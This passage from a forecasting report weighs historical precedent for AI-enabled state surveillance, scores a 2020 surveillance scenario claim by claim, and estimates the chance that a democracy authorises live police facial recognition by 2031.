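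Lin's ruling also did not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude. The Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June, according to MeriTalk, and planned to finish by 30 September (Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep AI from the department, though the dispute probably helped produce the clause in OpenAI's contract. Apple and Google had more power because Britain's government could not replace people's phones, whereas the Pentagon could change suppliers. The tally excludes the Anthropic dispute because the US government never proposed a surveillance system.

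### Three readings of the history

One view is that the record is still useful for forecasting because the same institutions make the decisions. Police chiefs buy the new tools, ministers defend them and judges hear the complaints. Live facial recognition in Britain followed much the same course as the DNA database. Police expanded it under loose rules, people sued, a court demanded clearer limits and the police carried on within them. In 2026 American judges kept the tax authorities from sharing addresses with ICE, and hundreds of local governments dropped their plate readers. Beraja's data also suggest that strong institutions withstand surveillance AI. According to Olvera, mature democracies did not become less democratic after importing it, even from China, while weak ones did.

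Those data can't show whether the software weakened democracies or whether governments that were already weakening their democracies bought it. A country can also move from one group to the other. The United States may be doing so, since V-Dem lowered its rating in 2025.

The opposing view is that history is a poor guide here, because AI works on data that governments already hold and needs no new mandate. An agency can add a language model to its files as a software update, leaving opponents no bill to defeat or identity card to refuse. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, argues that this has "no real historical precursors". It calls even the FBI's paper index cards on alleged communists in the 1950s and 1960s archaic by comparison. Its main concern is that people will change their behaviour because they expect a machine to notice it. Same-sex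 relationships and marijuana use became acceptable partly because people could try them while they were still illegal, which would be much harder under constant monitoring.

Governments have used records they already held against minorities, without collecting much new information. The German occupiers of the Netherlands turned an existing population register against Jews in 1941, and the US Census Bureau used existing census answers to give the army block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans. AI makes it easier to do this to everyone at once, and to include letters, messages and video that clerks could never have reviewed.

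In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a paper led from Oxford University, Barez, Friend and colleagues also doubt that existing institutions are enough. They argue that four features of AI have repeatedly helped democracies get around formal limits: mass data intake, opaque reasoning, automated prediction and real-time speed. Their examples include SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and a plan in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe to identify children at risk. Both cases can equally support the first view, because a Dutch court stopped SyRI in 2020 and the Danish plan never reached routine use.

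Barez and colleagues propose three technical safeguards. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they barely depend on any one person's record. Certified explanations would let a court check whether a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, had influenced a decision. Tools for the public, such as software that scrambles faces in pictures, would make people harder to identify. Differential privacy has a narrow use here because it protects people in statistics and models, while a police officer searching for a suspect wants that one person's record. Barez and colleagues concede that it can't stop a state from installing cameras.

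A third view is that the tools are weaker than either side assumes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that any system that predicts who is dangerous must either accuse many innocent people or miss real threats. Because threats are rare, most alerts are false, which is the problem Total Information Awareness would have faced. Software that is right 99 per cent of the time would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every million people scanned. If officials check every alert, they lose the speed that made the software attractive.

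People also adapt to surveillance by wearing masks, inventing slang and moving to private chats, so the patterns a surveillance system has learned stop working. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how China's rulers swing between tight and loose control as a result. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. Public anger at the pandemic controls grew into nationwide demonstrations that November, and the government abandoned most of the controls within weeks.

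Better software can reduce false alarms. A second check that was also right 99 per cent of the time would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. They usually aren't, because both checks rely on much the same data. Errors may also restrain governments less than the authors hope. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on a false match, and ICE officials told Congress that agents could trust a match over a birth certificate. Inaccurate systems can still frighten people. Olvera cites a study that found fewer protests after public security agencies bought AI software for their cameras.

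The three views are partly about different tools. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already wants, and the results from the Croydon cameras support this. They doubt that it can pick out future troublemakers from a whole population, and no such attempt has yet proved worthwhile, which suggests they are right. A third use falls between these two: searching existing records for people who match a description or have expressed an opinion. Language models have improved this use the most, and it leaves the fewest proposals and votes to count.

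### A scenario from 2020

*COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments* (Clark, 2020) is a scenario for surveillance in 2025, published in July 2020 by the forecasting platform Foretell, which later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, presented it as a possible future to watch for and gave no probability, so only its individual claims can be scored.

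| Claim about 2025 | What had happened by the end of that year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| China would have the most advanced AI surveillance | It had some 600 million cameras, increasingly with AI | Right |
| Autocracies would export the technology widely | China was the main supplier and sold disproportionately to autocracies | Right |
| Most of the technology would come from autocracies | Democracies' police bought mainly from American, Japanese and Israeli companies | Half right |
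| Public opposition in democracies would lead to laws limiting surveillance | The EU and fifteen American states had limits, but Britain expanded facial recognition without a law | Half right |
| Pandemic systems would become general surveillance tools | Democracies had ended nearly all of them by 2023 | Wrong |
| Americans would notice little overt surveillance | Thousands of police agencies used plate readers, and immigration agents scanned faces in the street | Wrong |
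| Researchers in democracies would shift from building surveillance to limiting its harms | Barez and colleagues found that safeguards still received little attention | Wrong |

The scenario scores three out of seven if a half-right claim counts as half a point. The two fully correct claims were already close to true when Clark wrote, since the Carnegie index had found Chinese suppliers in 63 countries in 2019. Past emergencies gave reason to doubt the pandemic claim, because Britain and the United States had both ended their wartime systems. Norway had also shut down its first tracing app the month before Clark wrote.

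Clark also listed eight measures that would show whether the scenario was coming true. Three were still marked as pending, including the use of facial recognition in American cities. The other five tracked publications, investment, government spending and press coverage, none of which directly measures what police are doing.

### Live facial recognition by 2031

If an established democracy other than Britain has no national authorisation for live facial recognition in December 2026, how likely is its parliament or government to formally authorise police to use it nationwide by December 2031? A law limited to serious crimes counts, but a regional law such as Hesse's does not.

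Live recognition has been feasible for nine years. The record covers six systems in six countries, and in 21 of these 36 cases the country still lacked the system nine years after it became feasible and remained under observation. The system was adopted in three of the 21 within the next five years, or 14 per cent. All three adoptions were among the six cases that concern police tools, a rate of 50 per cent. Those six are a closer comparison for a police camera than the full 21, which include identity cards and censuses, but all three adoptions were of DNA databases. Averaging the two rates gives a five-year adoption rate of 32 per cent.

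The grid records routine use, but this question is about formal authorisation. Four of the 14 police systems in the tally that reached routine use began without a specific law. Multiplying 32 per cent by 10/14 to adjust for this gives 23 per cent.

The estimate also needs adjusting for AI itself. Facial recognition is far more accurate than it was in 2017, and other governments can now cite British arrest figures, but the EU's rules and the need for officers near the cameras still slow adoption. Raising the yearly rate of adoption by half seems reasonable, though no data can yet settle the right figure. This raises the chance of authorisation from 23 per cent to 32 per cent, because the chance of no authorisation falls from 77 per cent to 0.77^1.5, or 68 per cent.

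| Assumed effect of AI on the yearly rate of adoption | Chance of authorisation by 2031 |
|---|---|
| Halved, because the tools disappoint | 12% |
| Unchanged, because the same institutions decide | 23% |
| Raised by half | 32% |
| Doubled, because the old brakes no longer hold | 41% |

The historical rates don't need to be adjusted for terrorism, because they already include laws that governments passed after attacks, such as the European phone-record directive. They don't need to be adjusted for the public's limited role either, because the police tools in the smaller class also required nothing from most people.

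The estimate of roughly 30 per cent applies to a country about which the forecaster knows nothing more. If the government has already drafted a law, as Sweden's has, the record of police plans is a better starting point. Of 17 decided plans, 14 (82 per cent) reached routine use, and the forecaster should subtract something from that figure for delays beyond 2031. If no minister has proposed a law, the chance is probably nearer 20 per cent.

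If each of ten such countries has a 30 per cent chance of authorising live recognition by the end of 2031, about three should do so. If their decisions were independent, the chance that none would do so is about 3 per cent, and the chance that seven or more would is about 1 per cent. Governments copy one another and react to the same attacks, so either extreme is more likely than that.
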